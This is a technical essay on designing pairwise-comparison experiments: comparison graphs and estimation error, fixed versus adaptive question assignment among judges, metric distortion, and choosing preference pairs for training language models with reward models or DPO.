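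Small changes can repair a bad graph. Joining the two ends of the chain into a ring reduces the largest squared error from 0.90 to 0.25. In the two-group design, only about four comparisons link the groups. If the learner raises that number to 57 and keeps the remaining comparisons within the groups, the largest squared error falls from 0.32 to 0.12. But the estimated gap between the groups then depends entirely on two replies. If those two are the kind of near-copies for which Bakshi and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry predictions fail, the resulting error shifts all ten replies in a group together. Using several linking pairs is safer because the learner can check whether they agree.

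### Why a few random partners are enough

The second design in the table uses only 40 pairs. One way to construct it is to arrange the replies in a circle and compare each with the next one and with the one eight places further round. Choosing partners at random works for the same reason.

Suppose each reply in a very large random graph has four partners, and judges compare each pair of partners once. Current that enters at one reply leaves along four lines. Each partner passes it on to three others, so it spreads over 12 lines, then 36, and so on. The resistance on the way out is

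$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{12} + \tfrac1{36} + \dots = \tfrac38.$$

The current meets the same resistance as it converges at the other end, for a total of 3/4 of an ohm. Most of this resistance comes from the first few lines, so the distance between the two replies hardly matters. On a chain, by contrast, all the current must pass through every resistor between them.

If judges compare each reply with $k$ random partners, the squared error is about $(k-1)/(k-2)$ times what it would be if they made the same number of comparisons but covered every pair. This factor is 2 for three partners, 1.5 for four and 1.125 for ten, and it doesn't grow with the number of replies.

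Graphs that have few lines but no bottleneck are called expanders. They matter most when the learner can't compare every pair. With 1,000 replies there are 499,500 pairs, but 2,000 comparisons are enough to give every reply four partners. The learner should fix each reply's number of partners rather than draw 2,000 pairs at random, which would leave about 18 replies with no partner. It should also check that the finished graph is connected, which takes a fraction of a second.

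### The same pattern with votes

Judges usually pick the better reply without saying how much better it is. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2016) studies this case for a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. It analyzes the minimax error, which is the smallest worst-case error that any estimation method can achieve when the scores lie within a known range.

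With $d$ items and $n$ comparisons, the total squared error over all the scores is at least of order $d^2/n$, whatever the graph. Maximum likelihood achieves an error of order at most

$$\frac{d}{\lambda_2\, n},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of $L/n$. It is small when the graph has a bottleneck. As Shah and colleagues work out, comparing every pair, using one reference, and using an expander with a constant number of partners all reach the best possible order, $d^2/n$. For the chain, the ring and the two joined groups, the minimax error lies between $d^3/n$ and $d^4/n$. If the number of items doubles, a learner with a good graph needs four times as many comparisons to keep the total error the same, while a learner with a chain needs at least eight times as many.

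These results leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds for a chain. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the minimax error is proportional to the trace of the pseudo-inverse of the Laplacian, which is proportional to the average effective resistance between items. The error would then be of order $d^3/n$ for a chain. In *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee and Courtade proved lower bounds that confirm one direction of the conjecture. The resistor calculation is therefore a reasonable way to compare graphs for votes too, as long as the scores aren't too far apart.

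Shah and colleagues also tried five graphs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each of three experiments, 140 workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities. Comparing every pair gave the best estimates and the chain gave the worst, which broadly matches the theory. These questions have right answers, so the experiments don't show what happens when judges disagree about what makes an item better.

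A learner could avoid choosing pairs by having judges rate items one at a time. In seven tasks on the same website, Shah and colleagues turned such ratings into comparisons and counted the errors, or the disagreements when there was no right answer. Direct comparisons did better in six of the tasks. In the circle task, 6% of direct comparisons were wrong, compared with 17% of those derived from ratings. Direct comparisons also took less time in all seven tasks.

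### When the outcome is nearly certain

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.0475 when judges prefer one reply 95% of the time. One even comparison therefore provides more information than five of these lopsided ones. In the circuit, an even comparison is a 4-ohm resistor and a 95-to-5 comparison is a 21-ohm one.

The variances in the table therefore have to be multiplied by four, even if all 20 replies are equally good. If judges compare every pair equally often, the standard error of a score difference is about 0.44. Judges would split about 70 to 30 between two replies whose scores differ by two standard errors, so 400 judges can't reliably order replies that are closer than that.

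Lopsided pairs also change which query is best for estimating a particular difference. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that when all comparisons are equally noisy, the best single addition for estimating the difference between two items is a direct comparison of them, which changes their resistance from $R$ to $R/(1+R)$. One comparison between the ends of the chain would reduce the squared error of their estimated difference from 0.90 to 0.47. Under Bradley–Terry, comparing each item with a third can be better. Suppose judges prefer the best reply to a middling one 95% of the time, and the middling one to the worst 95% of the time. The model then implies that they prefer the best to the worst 99.7% of the time. After 100 direct comparisons of the best and worst replies, the variance of their estimated difference is about 3.6. With 50 comparisons of the best and middling replies and 50 of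 the middling and worst, it is about 0.84.

Comparing each of two replies with a third exactly halfway between them is more efficient than comparing the two directly only when judges would prefer the better reply more than about 96.5% of the time. So a learner doesn't have to match replies closely, but it does need to avoid pairs whose outcome is almost certain.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk warn in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) that if every observer gives the same answer, the size of the difference can't be estimated reliably. If one link of the chain is a 95-to-5 pair, there is a 34% chance that all 21 judges prefer the better reply. If they do, maximum likelihood puts the two parts of the chain infinitely far apart. Shah and colleagues assume a limit on the scores for the same reason, since the minimax error is infinite without one.

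### Choosing pairs without knowing the scores

The best pairs to compare depend on the scores the learner is trying to find out. One response is to design for the worst case, as Mukherjee and colleagues do. All pairs then count as equally informative, so the learner spreads the comparisons evenly. This is simple and hard to get badly wrong, but it can waste many comparisons. Suppose ten of the replies are equally good, ten are equally bad, and judges prefer a good reply to a bad one 95% of the time. More than half the comparisons would then be between a good reply and a bad one.

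Another option is to choose pairs using a prior guess at the order. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, who work on image quality, advise comparing neighbours in the expected order and leaving out pairs with an obvious winner. For images, this order is often known in advance because heavier compression makes an image look worse. Scores from an older reward model could provide a rough order for an AI assistant's replies. But comparing each reply only with its immediate neighbours produces a chain, and comparing replies only within two guessed groups leaves the groups unconnected.

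The learner can avoid both problems by mixing near and far pairs. In the example with ten good and ten bad replies, the learner might guess which replies belong to each group, make 360 comparisons within the groups, and spread the other 40 evenly over pairs with one reply from each group. The table shows the variance of the estimated score difference for the even design and for this mixture.

| Pair of replies | Every pair equally | 360 within guessed groups, 40 across |
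|---|---|---|
| Guess correct: both good | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Guess correct: one good, one bad | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Guess useless: both good, same guessed group | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Guess useless: both good, different guessed groups | 0.32 | 0.48 |

"Useless" means that each guessed group contains five good replies and five bad ones. When the guess is correct, the mixture gives better estimates for the pairs that are hard to order. The variance between good and bad replies is larger, but this does little harm because their true difference of 2.94 is still 3.5 standard errors. A useless guess increases the variance for some pairs by half, which is undesirable but tolerable. If the guess were correct but only 8 comparisons were made across the groups, the difference between good and bad replies would be less than two standard errors, so pairs that span the groups need a substantial share of the comparisons.

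### What fixing the pairs costs

How much a learner loses by choosing the pairs in advance depends on the goal. The loss can be large if the goal is to order every pair correctly, including near-ties. Zhao and Jun analyse $d$ separate pairs whose score differences are all 1 except for one small difference, $\varepsilon$. The number of answers needed to order a pair is roughly proportional to one over the squared difference. A learner that chooses in advance, without knowing which pair is close, must give every pair the $1/\varepsilon^2$ answers that the closest one needs, for a total of order $d/\varepsilon^2$. An adaptive learner settles the easy pairs quickly and needs only about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 20 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these formulas give 2,000 and 120, ignoring constants and logarithms.

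The example fits 20 prompts with two replies each, because answers about one pair give no information about the others. It is less relevant to 20 replies to a single prompt, where different pairs share replies. Requiring every pair to be settled is also a strict standard. When two replies differ by 0.1, judges split 52.5 to 47.5, and a developer may not care which one wins.

Choosing only pairs that appear nearly tied can work badly, even for an adaptive learner. Zhao and Jun simulated 100 pairs described by 15 features. Forty of the pairs were nearly tied and had much the same features. A method that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated difference used its queries on those 40. It learned little about the other features and did much worse than every other method, including random choice. Their proposed rule subtracts the estimated difference from the width of its confidence interval,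 so it favours pairs that are both close and poorly measured.

Zhao and Jun's rule predicted held-out answers best on recorded human preferences from an Anthropic data set. D-optimal design, which used no answers in this experiment, did well early on and then improved little. When the trained reward models were used to choose the best of eight new replies, the rule's advantage over D-optimal design was smaller, and some confidence intervals for its improvements over other methods included zero. A fixed design also gives valid confidence intervals from the first set of answers, an advantage these results don't measure. The theoretical version of Zhao and Jun's procedure ends by putting all the queries from its main rounds to judges again, because the confidence bound doesn't hold for queries chosen using earlier answers.

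Fixing the pairs can be inefficient for a different reason when only the best item matters. Comparisons between two poor items then contribute little, but the learner doesn't know at the start which items are poor. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek measured this inefficiency in simulations where one person says how many times better one alternative is than another. The noise is the same for every pair, so the Bradley–Terry complication doesn't arise.

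All the methods started from the same random connected set of $n$ comparisons among $n$ alternatives, then chose $n$ more. A-optimal design chose them to minimise the total variance of the scores, using only the comparison graph. The adaptive method, ALEC, ranked the alternatives after every answer and paired the current leader with the highest-ranked alternative it hadn't yet been compared with. A "frozen" version ranked them once, after the first $n$ answers, and followed that order to the end. The table shows how often each method found the best alternative.

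| Alternatives | Noise (standard deviation) | Random | A-optimal | Frozen | ALEC | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.30 | 74.9% | 77.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 66.3% | 69.0% | 73.0% | 74.3% | 76.6% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 74.2% | 77.5% | 79.9% | 82.1% | 85.5% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 61.4% | 60.6% | 66.5% | 68.2% | 76.1% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 43.8% | 47.9% | 49.9% | 56.0% | 67.5% |

ALEC found the best alternative more often than A-optimal design in all nine settings that Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested. A-optimal design did well at ranking all the alternatives, which is closer to what it optimises. With 15 alternatives and noise of 0.30, A-optimal design was no better than random choice at finding the best alternative.

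The frozen version is in effect a two-round design, since its second batch depends only on the answers to the first. In eight of the nine settings, it achieved more than half of ALEC's advantage over A-optimal design. The exception was the hardest setting, with 15 alternatives and the most noise, where the first ranking was often wrong and continuing to revise it helped.

A learner that can't have a second round can make up for it with more comparisons. With 45 comparisons among 15 alternatives, ALEC found the best one in 85.9%, 75.2% and 65.2% of runs at the three noise levels. A fixed design that compared all 105 pairs found it in 85.5%, 76.1% and 67.5%. The fixed design therefore needed at most about 2.3 times as many comparisons to do about as well. For 400 judges and 20 replies, this favours spreading the comparisons evenly if the learner wants all the scores. If it wants only the best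 reply and the judges don't all answer at once, it should keep some of them for a second round among the leading replies.

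## Dividing the questions among judges

Besides listing pairs, the designer must decide which judge answers which question and whether later judges' questions may depend on earlier judges' answers. This dependence matters most when the learner has to pick one option for people who disagree.

### Preferences as distances

The Bradley–Terry model gives each reply a single score that applies to all judges, whereas Ebadian and colleagues let judges' preferences differ. As in Massimino and Davenport's model, judges and replies are points in a space, and a judge prefers the nearer of two replies. The distance from a judge to the reply the learner picks measures how bad that choice is for the judge. The learner doesn't know where these points are, or even how many dimensions the space has. The distances only have to satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning a detour through a third point is never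 shorter than the direct route.

The learner wants the reply with the smallest total distance from all the judges but sees only the answers to comparisons. Distortion is the total distance of the reply it picks divided by that of the best reply, in the worst case over all possible positions. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) describes this as a game in which the learner picks a reply and an adversary then picks distances that fit the answers and make the distortion as large as possible.

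Suppose there are two replies, 3 and 7, and all 400 judges compare them, with 200 preferring each. The learner picks reply 3. The 200 judges who preferred reply 7 might be at reply 7, two units from reply 3, while the other 200 might be halfway between the two replies. The total distance from the judges is then 200 × 2 + 200 × 1 = 600 for reply 3 and 200 for reply 7, so the ratio is 3. No rule can guarantee a distortion below 3 without making random choices, even if every judge ranks every reply. In 2020, Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule that achieves 3.

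### What each kind of adaptivity is worth

Ebadian and colleagues work out the lowest distortion a learner can guarantee with $m$ options and $t$ comparisons per judge, if there are enough judges. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Questions may depend on | Lowest guaranteed distortion | 1,000 options, 10 comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| Other judges' answers and the judge's own | $m/t$ | 100 |
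| Other judges' answers only | between $m/t$ and $m/t + \log m$ | 100 to 110 |
| The judge's own answers only | $m^2/t^2$, up to logarithms | 10,000 |
| No answers | $m^2/t$ | 100,000 |

Every guarantee in the table comes from a method that consults each judge once. The matching limits apply even to a learner that can consult each judge any number of times, so repeat consultations could improve the guarantees by at most logarithmic factors.

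The limit for a fixed design comes from the pair that the fewest judges compare. In the running example, 400 questions cover 190 pairs, so some pair gets at most two judges. Suppose that pair is replies 3 and 7, that everyone who sees reply 3 prefers it, and that everyone who sees reply 7 prefers it to anything except reply 3. The learner has to pick reply 3, because all the judges might be located exactly at reply 3, which would make the ratio for any other choice infinite.

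But 398 judges have never compared reply 3 with reply 7. They might all be at reply 7, two units from every other reply. Those who chose reply 3 over something else were then breaking a tie. If the other two judges are one unit from every reply, the judges' total distance is 398 × 2 + 2 = 798 from reply 3 and 2 from reply 7. Therefore, no fixed design for this example can guarantee a distortion below 399. In general, the limit is at least $m(m-1)/t - 1$.

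Adapting across judges lowers the limit but doesn't remove it. Each of the 400 comparisons involves two replies, so some reply appears at most 40 times and at least 360 judges never see it. Those judges might all be at that reply, or all far from it and close to the others, so the distortion could be 19 whether or not the learner picks it.

These limits describe the worst case. In the fixed design, the adversary decides which two judges compare replies 3 and 7. If the learner assigns pairs at random, which needs no extra judges or questions, the chance of drawing the only two judges who don't strictly prefer reply 7 is 1 in 79,800. Two judges are still a poor sample. If 70% of all judges prefer reply 7, both judges drawn will choose reply 3 about 9% of the time.

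### Picking one reply

Ebadian and colleagues' method for a fixed design spreads the comparisons evenly. In the running example, with the assignment randomised, it works as follows.

1. Write out all 190 pairs twice, fill the last 20 places with randomly chosen pairs, shuffle the list and give each judge one line.
2. For each pair, draw an arrow from the reply with more votes to the other one. If they tie, draw it either way.
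3. Pick a reply from which every other reply can be reached along one or two arrows.

The reply with the most outgoing arrows always qualifies. If it could not reach some reply within two steps, that reply would beat it and everything it beats, and so would have more outgoing arrows.

To see why this limits distortion, let $D$ be the distance between replies 3 and 7. A judge who prefers reply 3 must be at least $D/2$ from reply 7. If $\ell$ judges prefer reply 3, reply 7 therefore costs at least $\ell D/2$. Choosing reply 3 instead of reply 7 adds at most $D$ for each of the $n$ judges, so

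$$\frac{\text{cost of reply 3}}{\text{cost of reply 7}} \leq 1 + \frac{2n}{\ell}.$$

Ebadian and colleagues prove that chains of judges work just as well, provided the chains don't share judges. If one judge prefers reply 3 to reply 12 and another prefers reply 12 to reply 7, the pair counts as one judge who prefers reply 3 to reply 7. In the fixed design, an arrow may come from a single vote, so $\ell$ is 1 and the method guarantees only a distortion of 801.

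The winner-stays-on contests do much better by this measure. Each of the 19 contests has 21 judges, at least 11 of whom vote for its winner. A chain from the final winner to any losing reply passes through contests that share no judges, so $\ell$ is 11 and the distortion is at most about 74.

This argument works for any order of contests, so the learner can also run a knockout. Ten contests take place at once, then five, and the rest take three more rounds. The guarantee is still 74, but the learner needs 5 rounds instead of 19. Anagnostides and Fotakis (2021), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, study knockouts in which each contest reveals the majority preference of the whole electorate. The distortion is then of order $\log m$ after $m-1$ contests, and no finite guarantee is possible with fewer.

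A method with a better guarantee can still do worse on ordinary data. Suppose each judge has a 60% chance of preferring reply 3 to any other reply, and the other 19 replies are evenly matched.

| Method | Guaranteed distortion | Chance of picking reply 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair about twice, most votes wins | no better than 399 | about 30% |
| Winner stays on, random order | 74 | 23% |
| Knockout, random draw | 74 | 43% |

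Reply 3 wins a contest with 21 judges 83% of the time. In the winner-stays-on method, it has to win 19 times in a row if it enters first, which it does 3% of the time, but only once if it enters last. In the knockout, it never needs more than five wins. A learner who chose among these methods by their guarantees alone could pick the worst of the three.

### Several questions per judge

With more questions per judge, the learner loses little by giving up within-judge adaptivity. Suppose each of the 400 judges makes five comparisons among the 20 replies. Ebadian and colleagues' method, which adapts only across judges, shows every judge in a group the same five pairs, drops the five losers and moves on to the next group. When fewer than ten replies remain, it shows as many pairs as it can. This takes six groups of 66 judges, and the distortion is at most about 25.

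If questions can also depend on the judge's own answers, the learner works with six replies and a group of 100 judges at a time. Each of the first 50 judges finds their favourite of the six by comparing them one after another, and that reply gets a point. Each of the next 49 finds their least favourite among the replies that still have points, and that reply loses a point. The only reply left with a point then joins five new ones for the next group. This takes four groups and reduces the guarantee from 25 to 17. With a fixed design, about ten judges compare each pair, and the best possible guarantee is between 79 and 161.

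Within-judge adaptivity helps on its own because the learner can use a judge's earlier answers to sort replies. A judge who prefers reply 3 to reply 12 and reply 12 to reply 7 must also prefer reply 3 to reply 7, so the learner can skip that question. This inference requires judges to be consistent, which the distance model assumes. The saving is small for short sessions. Sorting 4 replies takes up to 5 comparisons and settles 6 pairs, while sorting 16 takes up to 49 and settles 120.

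#### A test with human judges

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested within-judge adaptivity on people. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between policies for allocating scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The 25 policies differed in outcomes such as life-years saved and survival rates by age group.

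Each worker answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones. Half the workers got the adaptive questions first, and three unrelated puzzles separated the two sets. For each set, the researchers calculated which policy had the highest worst-case value to that worker, given the answers. Finally, they asked the worker to choose between the two recommended policies.

After the researchers removed careless and repeated responses, 193 workers remained. Of the 155 who preferred one recommendation to the other, 94 (61%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points) chose the one based on adaptive questions. The rest chose the one based on random questions.

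This is good evidence that ten well-chosen questions beat ten random ones. It is weaker evidence for adaptivity, because Johnston and colleagues didn't test a fixed set of ten well-chosen questions. The workers' preferences did vary enough that adaptive questions could have helped, since 128 of the 193 gave a sequence of answers that nobody else gave.

The study also shows that it is easy to adapt each judge's questions to that judge's earlier answers. The researchers worked out the next question in advance for all 29,523 possible sequences of up to nine answers, so nobody had to wait for a computation.

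#### One early poll

A learner can also get most of the benefit of across-judge adaptivity from a single piece of information about the other judges. In *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, Frank and Peters (2026) first ask every judge for their favourite reply. Each judge then approves replies from the top of their own list until the approved replies include the favourites of about 38% of judges. The reply with the most approvals wins. The distortion is at most 4.24, and each judge makes a number of comparisons proportional to $m$. If judges instead approve, say, their top five replies without knowing what others like, the distortion can be arbitrarily large.

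The method as described requires every judge to answer twice, but Frank and Peters show that the first poll can use a random sample. By their formula, polling 159 of the 400 judges is enough for a distortion of at most 5.2 with 95% probability, if judges stop approving at 32% instead of 38%. If those 159 judges rank all 20 replies in their one visit, the learner can work out their approvals later and nobody has to come back. This requires much more reading, since every judge has to look at all 20 replies. Ebadian and colleagues' paper left open whether any method can keep distortion below a constant with a number of comparisons proportional to $m$ and without using other judges' answers.

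### Choosing comments that represent everyone

Sometimes the learner has to pick several options that together represent a divided group. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) study this problem for Polis, where organisers want a short list of comments that represents minorities as well as the majority. In a Polis discussion about ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments, but each participant voted on only about 11.

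Halpern and colleagues use a standard called justified representation. For a list of $k$ comments, it requires that whenever a group of at least $1/k$ of the participants all agree with the same comment, at least one of them agrees with a comment on the list.

Counting approvals can't ensure this. Suppose the list has two places, half the participants agree only with comment 1, and the other half agree only with comments 2 and 3. Each comment has 50% support, but a fair list must include comment 1. The learner can discover that comment 1 is required only from people who vote on at least two of the three comments, because their answers show that comments 2 and 3 have the same supporters. With a fixed assignment, the learner doesn't know in advance which comments to show together, so the number of participants it needs grows at least as fast as $m^2$.

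When the list has six or more places, the number of participants needed can grow at least as fast as $m^3$, because in some cases even votes on every pair of comments don't reveal which one the list needs. Halpern and colleagues also prove a bound of $m^{11}$ and conclude that fixed assignment is impractical. But that bound first applies at 72 places, where it still allows a learner with fewer participants to succeed 72 times out of 73. It forces the chance of success below one half only for lists of about 3,700 comments. For lists of five and ten, the proven lower bounds are $m^2$ and $m^3$ respectively, although Halpern and colleagues conjecture that the exponent keeps growing with $k$.

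Their adaptive method starts with an arbitrary list and shows it to new participants together with some of the other comments. If replacing a comment would do enough for participants who agree with little or nothing on the list, the method makes the swap and continues with new participants. The number of participants needed grows only as $m \log m$ in $m$, but as $k^6 \log k$ in $k$. For 5 places, 197 comments, 20 votes per participant and 95% certainty, the formula gives more than four billion participants. The proofs therefore don't establish that adaptivity helps in a discussion of this size.

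The experimental results are more encouraging. Halpern and colleagues used data from 13 Polis discussions with 87 to 1,000 participants. Each participant voted on 20 comments, and the methods selected lists of 5, 7 or 10 comments. A refined version of the method, which reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often, met a sufficient condition for justified representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the most popular comments met it in 62%, even with access to every vote.

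They also combined votes from a conservative forum and a general politics forum on Reddit. About a quarter of these voters agreed with at most one of the ten most popular comments. A method that used all the votes to select comments for fair representation reduced that share to less than 10%, and the refined adaptive method did about as well using 20 votes from each of 608 voters.

These tests don't show that fixed assignment fails, because Halpern and colleagues didn't try showing each participant 20 random comments and then choosing the list fairly. They also used software to predict most of the votes, which were missing from the data, and removed comments with more than 60% approval because these made the problem too easy. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) found that most of the votes cast in its 18 Polis data sets were approvals, so a list that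 covers nearly everyone may be easy to find in practice. The case for adaptivity is strongest when support is scattered and few comments are widely popular.

### Objections to adapting across judges

Adapting questions across judges gives them different roles. In the knockout, the first 210 judges choose among all 20 replies, while the last 21 see only the two finalists and may dislike both. A fixed design with random assignment also gives judges different questions, but everyone has the same chance of getting each one. Ebadian and colleagues suggest studying a stricter kind of equality, in which all judges answer the same questions. With one comparison per judge, that would cover only two of the 20 replies.

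Adaptive designs are also easier to manipulate, because early answers determine what later judges see. Halpern and colleagues mention this as a reason to prefer a fixed design. In a contest with 21 judges, 11 people acting together can permanently remove any reply. If the learner instead assigns the same 11 people at random across all the pairs, only about one of them will see that reply.

The result can also depend on the order in which judges arrive. If office workers answer in the morning and students in the evening, the morning's contests reflect only the office workers' preferences. The guarantee of 74 holds for any order of arrival, but it is too weak to offer much reassurance. A learner who has a list of judges in advance can assign them to rounds at random. If volunteers choose when to arrive, the learner can ask a share of each day's judges about randomly chosen pairs and check whether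 the answers change over time.

Early mistakes persist if the learner eliminates replies. In the knockout example, reply 3 has a 17% chance of being eliminated in the first round, and no later judge can bring it back. It is safer to use every answer in the final estimate and show weak replies less often without dropping them. Chatbot Arena's sampling rule does this, and Halpern and colleagues' method lets a rejected comment return to the list.

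On a platform like Polis, comments arrive over time too. Halpern and colleagues warn that a comment submitted late loses its guarantee of fair treatment if too few participants are left to vote on it. An assignment fixed in advance can't include a late comment. Either way, organisers need a deadline for comments, which Polis has used in the past.

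## Choosing preference data to train a language model

The methods so far score or select replies that already exist. A developer who trains a language model on preferences wants better replies to future prompts, and the training changes what the model writes. The developer should therefore label the pairs that most improve the trained model, which may not be the pairs most useful for estimating how good the current replies are.

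### From prompts to a trained model

The developer's work has five steps:

1. Draw prompts that resemble the requests the model will get.
2. Have the current model write several replies to each prompt.
3. Choose which pairs of replies to label, before any judge has answered. Both replies in a pair must answer the same prompt.
4. Collect the judges' answers.
5. Either fit a reward model and train the language model to score highly on it, or train the language model directly on the answers.

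Developers often generate only a few replies per prompt and label either one pair or every pair. Han and colleagues propose generating many replies and labelling only the most informative pairs, because generating a reply costs far less than a human label. With 100 prompts and 20 replies to each, there are 19,000 pairs. If each reply had a separate score, the developer would need at least 19 comparisons per prompt to connect its replies, or 1,900 in all. With 400 judges who each make one comparison, the developer has to rely on features, so that a comparison for one prompt also helps estimate the scores of replies to the others.

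The best-known way to train directly on the answers is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO defines a reply's score as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the reply's probability under the starting model, $\pi$ is its probability under the model being trained, and $\beta$ is a number the developer sets. It adjusts the model so that these scores fit the judges' answers under Bradley–Terry. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and training has doubled the probability of reply 3 and halved that of reply 7. Their scores then differ by log 4 ≈ 1.39, so the predicted share of judges who prefer reply 3 is 80%. According to Liu and colleagues, a separate reward model can be the better choice when labels are scarce or the preference model is wrong, while DPO is most attractive when the language model can represent the preferences well.

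Both routes pursue the same objective,

$$J(\pi) = \text{average reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's replies have moved from the starting model's.

### Designing for the trained model

Han and colleagues judge a design by the value of $J$ that the trained model reaches, rather than by how accurately the reward is estimated. An error that raises the scores of all replies to a prompt equally does no harm, and an error about a feature does little harm if the model's replies hardly vary in that feature.

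They prove upper and lower bounds on the loss in $J$, and both are proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels and $\Sigma_D$ is the average information matrix of the design's pairs, without the factor $p(1-p)$. The matrix $I$ measures how much the features vary among the replies that the ideal trained model would give to the same prompt. The whole expression is roughly the average squared error in the scores of replies the model is likely to write.

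Suppose the pool contains pairs that differ by one unit of detail and pairs that differ by one unit of formality. The model's replies to a typical prompt have a standard deviation of 0.9 in detail and 0.1 in formality. With $n_1$ labels about detail and $n_2$ about formality, the criterion is proportional to $0.81/n_1 + 0.01/n_2$. The best split of 400 labels is 360 to 40, in proportion to the standard deviations. A D-optimal design would split the labels equally and would need 656 in total to do as well by this criterion.

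When every reply has its own score, the criterion is proportional to the average effective resistance between two replies that the model writes independently to the same prompt. Pairs that help distinguish common replies therefore matter more than those that distinguish rare ones.

The developer doesn't know the ideal trained model, so Han and colleagues compute $I$ from the starting model. They prove that the resulting design is within a constant factor of the best one, where the constant depends on how far apart the two models' parameters are. Their algorithm has five steps:

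1. Run each prompt and reply through the starting model and take the last internal vector as the reply's features.
2. Fit a linear function of these features to the starting model's log-probabilities. This gives a simple approximation of the model, from which the program computes $I$.
3. For each candidate pair, take the difference between the two feature vectors and multiply it by $\beta$.
4. Use the Frank–Wolfe method to find the weights on pairs that minimise the criterion, with a small constant added to the information matrix so that it has an inverse.
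5. Draw pairs at random according to these weights, have judges label them, and train with DPO.

Steps 1 and 2 treat a large neural network as if it were linear in a few features. Liu and colleagues note that researchers haven't fully studied how good such approximations are.

### What the guarantees promise

In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) aim to learn a reward model whose top-ranked reply is close in quality to the truly best reply, even on the prompt in the pool where the gap is largest. They don't require the model to pick the exact best reply, because two replies can be almost equally good. Their method, ODPO, computes a G-optimal design over all the feature differences in the pool, collects the labels in one batch and fits the reward weights once.

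With $d$ features and $T$ labels, the loss is provably at most of order $d/\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can guarantee a loss of smaller order. But the constants in the two bounds are far apart. With 16 features and 10,000 labels, the upper bound is 15.6 and the lower bound is 0.0003, although the loss can't exceed 2 under the proof's assumptions. The upper bound falls below 2 only after more than 900,000 labels. A developer can therefore use these bounds to see how the loss scales with $d$ and $T$, but not to decide how many labels to buy.

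Quadrupling the number of labels halves Scheid and colleagues' bound and cuts Han and colleagues' to a quarter. A program that picks the top-scoring reply can lose about as much as the error in the scores. A model with a KL penalty shifts its probabilities gradually as the scores change, so near the optimum a small error causes a loss of only about the error squared. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that the squared error bounds the loss under any strongly convex penalty, not just the KL divergence. Their model also allows cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

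Han and colleagues' guarantee holds only with enough labels, and more are needed as the number of parameters grows. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2-large on 175 labels. Liu and colleagues list 1,280 features for that model, so the guarantee almost certainly doesn't cover this experiment.

The pool should also be complete before the developer chooses any pairs. Scheid and colleagues consider a developer who receives one prompt at a time and must pick a pair for it before seeing the next. They prove that for some sequences of prompts the loss never shrinks, however many labels the developer collects. A developer who sees the whole pool can give extra labels to an unusual prompt.

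### When random choice misses something

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can fail. In their example, each prompt has two replies, and each reply is described by two features. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts and 400 labels. For 9,999 of the prompts, the better reply's features minus the worse one's are (1, 0). For the last prompt, the difference is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights on the two features are about 9.2 and 16, so the better reply scores about 9.2 points higher on every prompt, and judges almost never pick the worse one.

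There is at least a 92% chance that a random sample misses the odd prompt and every judge picks the better reply. Das and colleagues limit the weight vector to its true length, and in this case maximum likelihood under that limit puts all the weight on the first feature. The resulting reward model ranks the two replies correctly for 9,999 prompts and wrongly for the odd one.

This is a serious failure if the odd prompt is, say, a request for help with a medical emergency. The average loss is tiny, at less than 0.001 points per prompt over all 10,000 prompts. The example doesn't require an adaptive design, because the odd prompt stands out by its features and a D-optimal design would give it half the labels before any judge had answered.

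Das and colleagues' method, Active Preference Optimization (APO), repeatedly picks the prompt and pair of replies whose score difference is most uncertain. They prove that its worst loss over all prompts shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. In the theoretical version, the uncertainty depends on the answers so far, because the method estimates $p(1-p)$ for each pair it has asked about. The practical version calculates uncertainty from the features alone, and Das and colleagues remark that this change wouldn't affect the theoretical result. A developer could therefore use the practical version to choose every pair before collecting any answers. Experiments with this version support choosing pairs by their features, but provide little evidence about the value of adapting to answers.

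The practical version selects each batch by ranking all pairs once, so it can fill a batch with near-duplicates. In an experiment on dialogue, the reward model was more accurate with 20 batches than with 5. Smaller batches may have reduced the duplication, but they also gave the model more rounds of training. A fixed design can avoid the duplication by updating the uncertainty after selecting each pair, as greedy selection does.

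### Building queries instead of listing them

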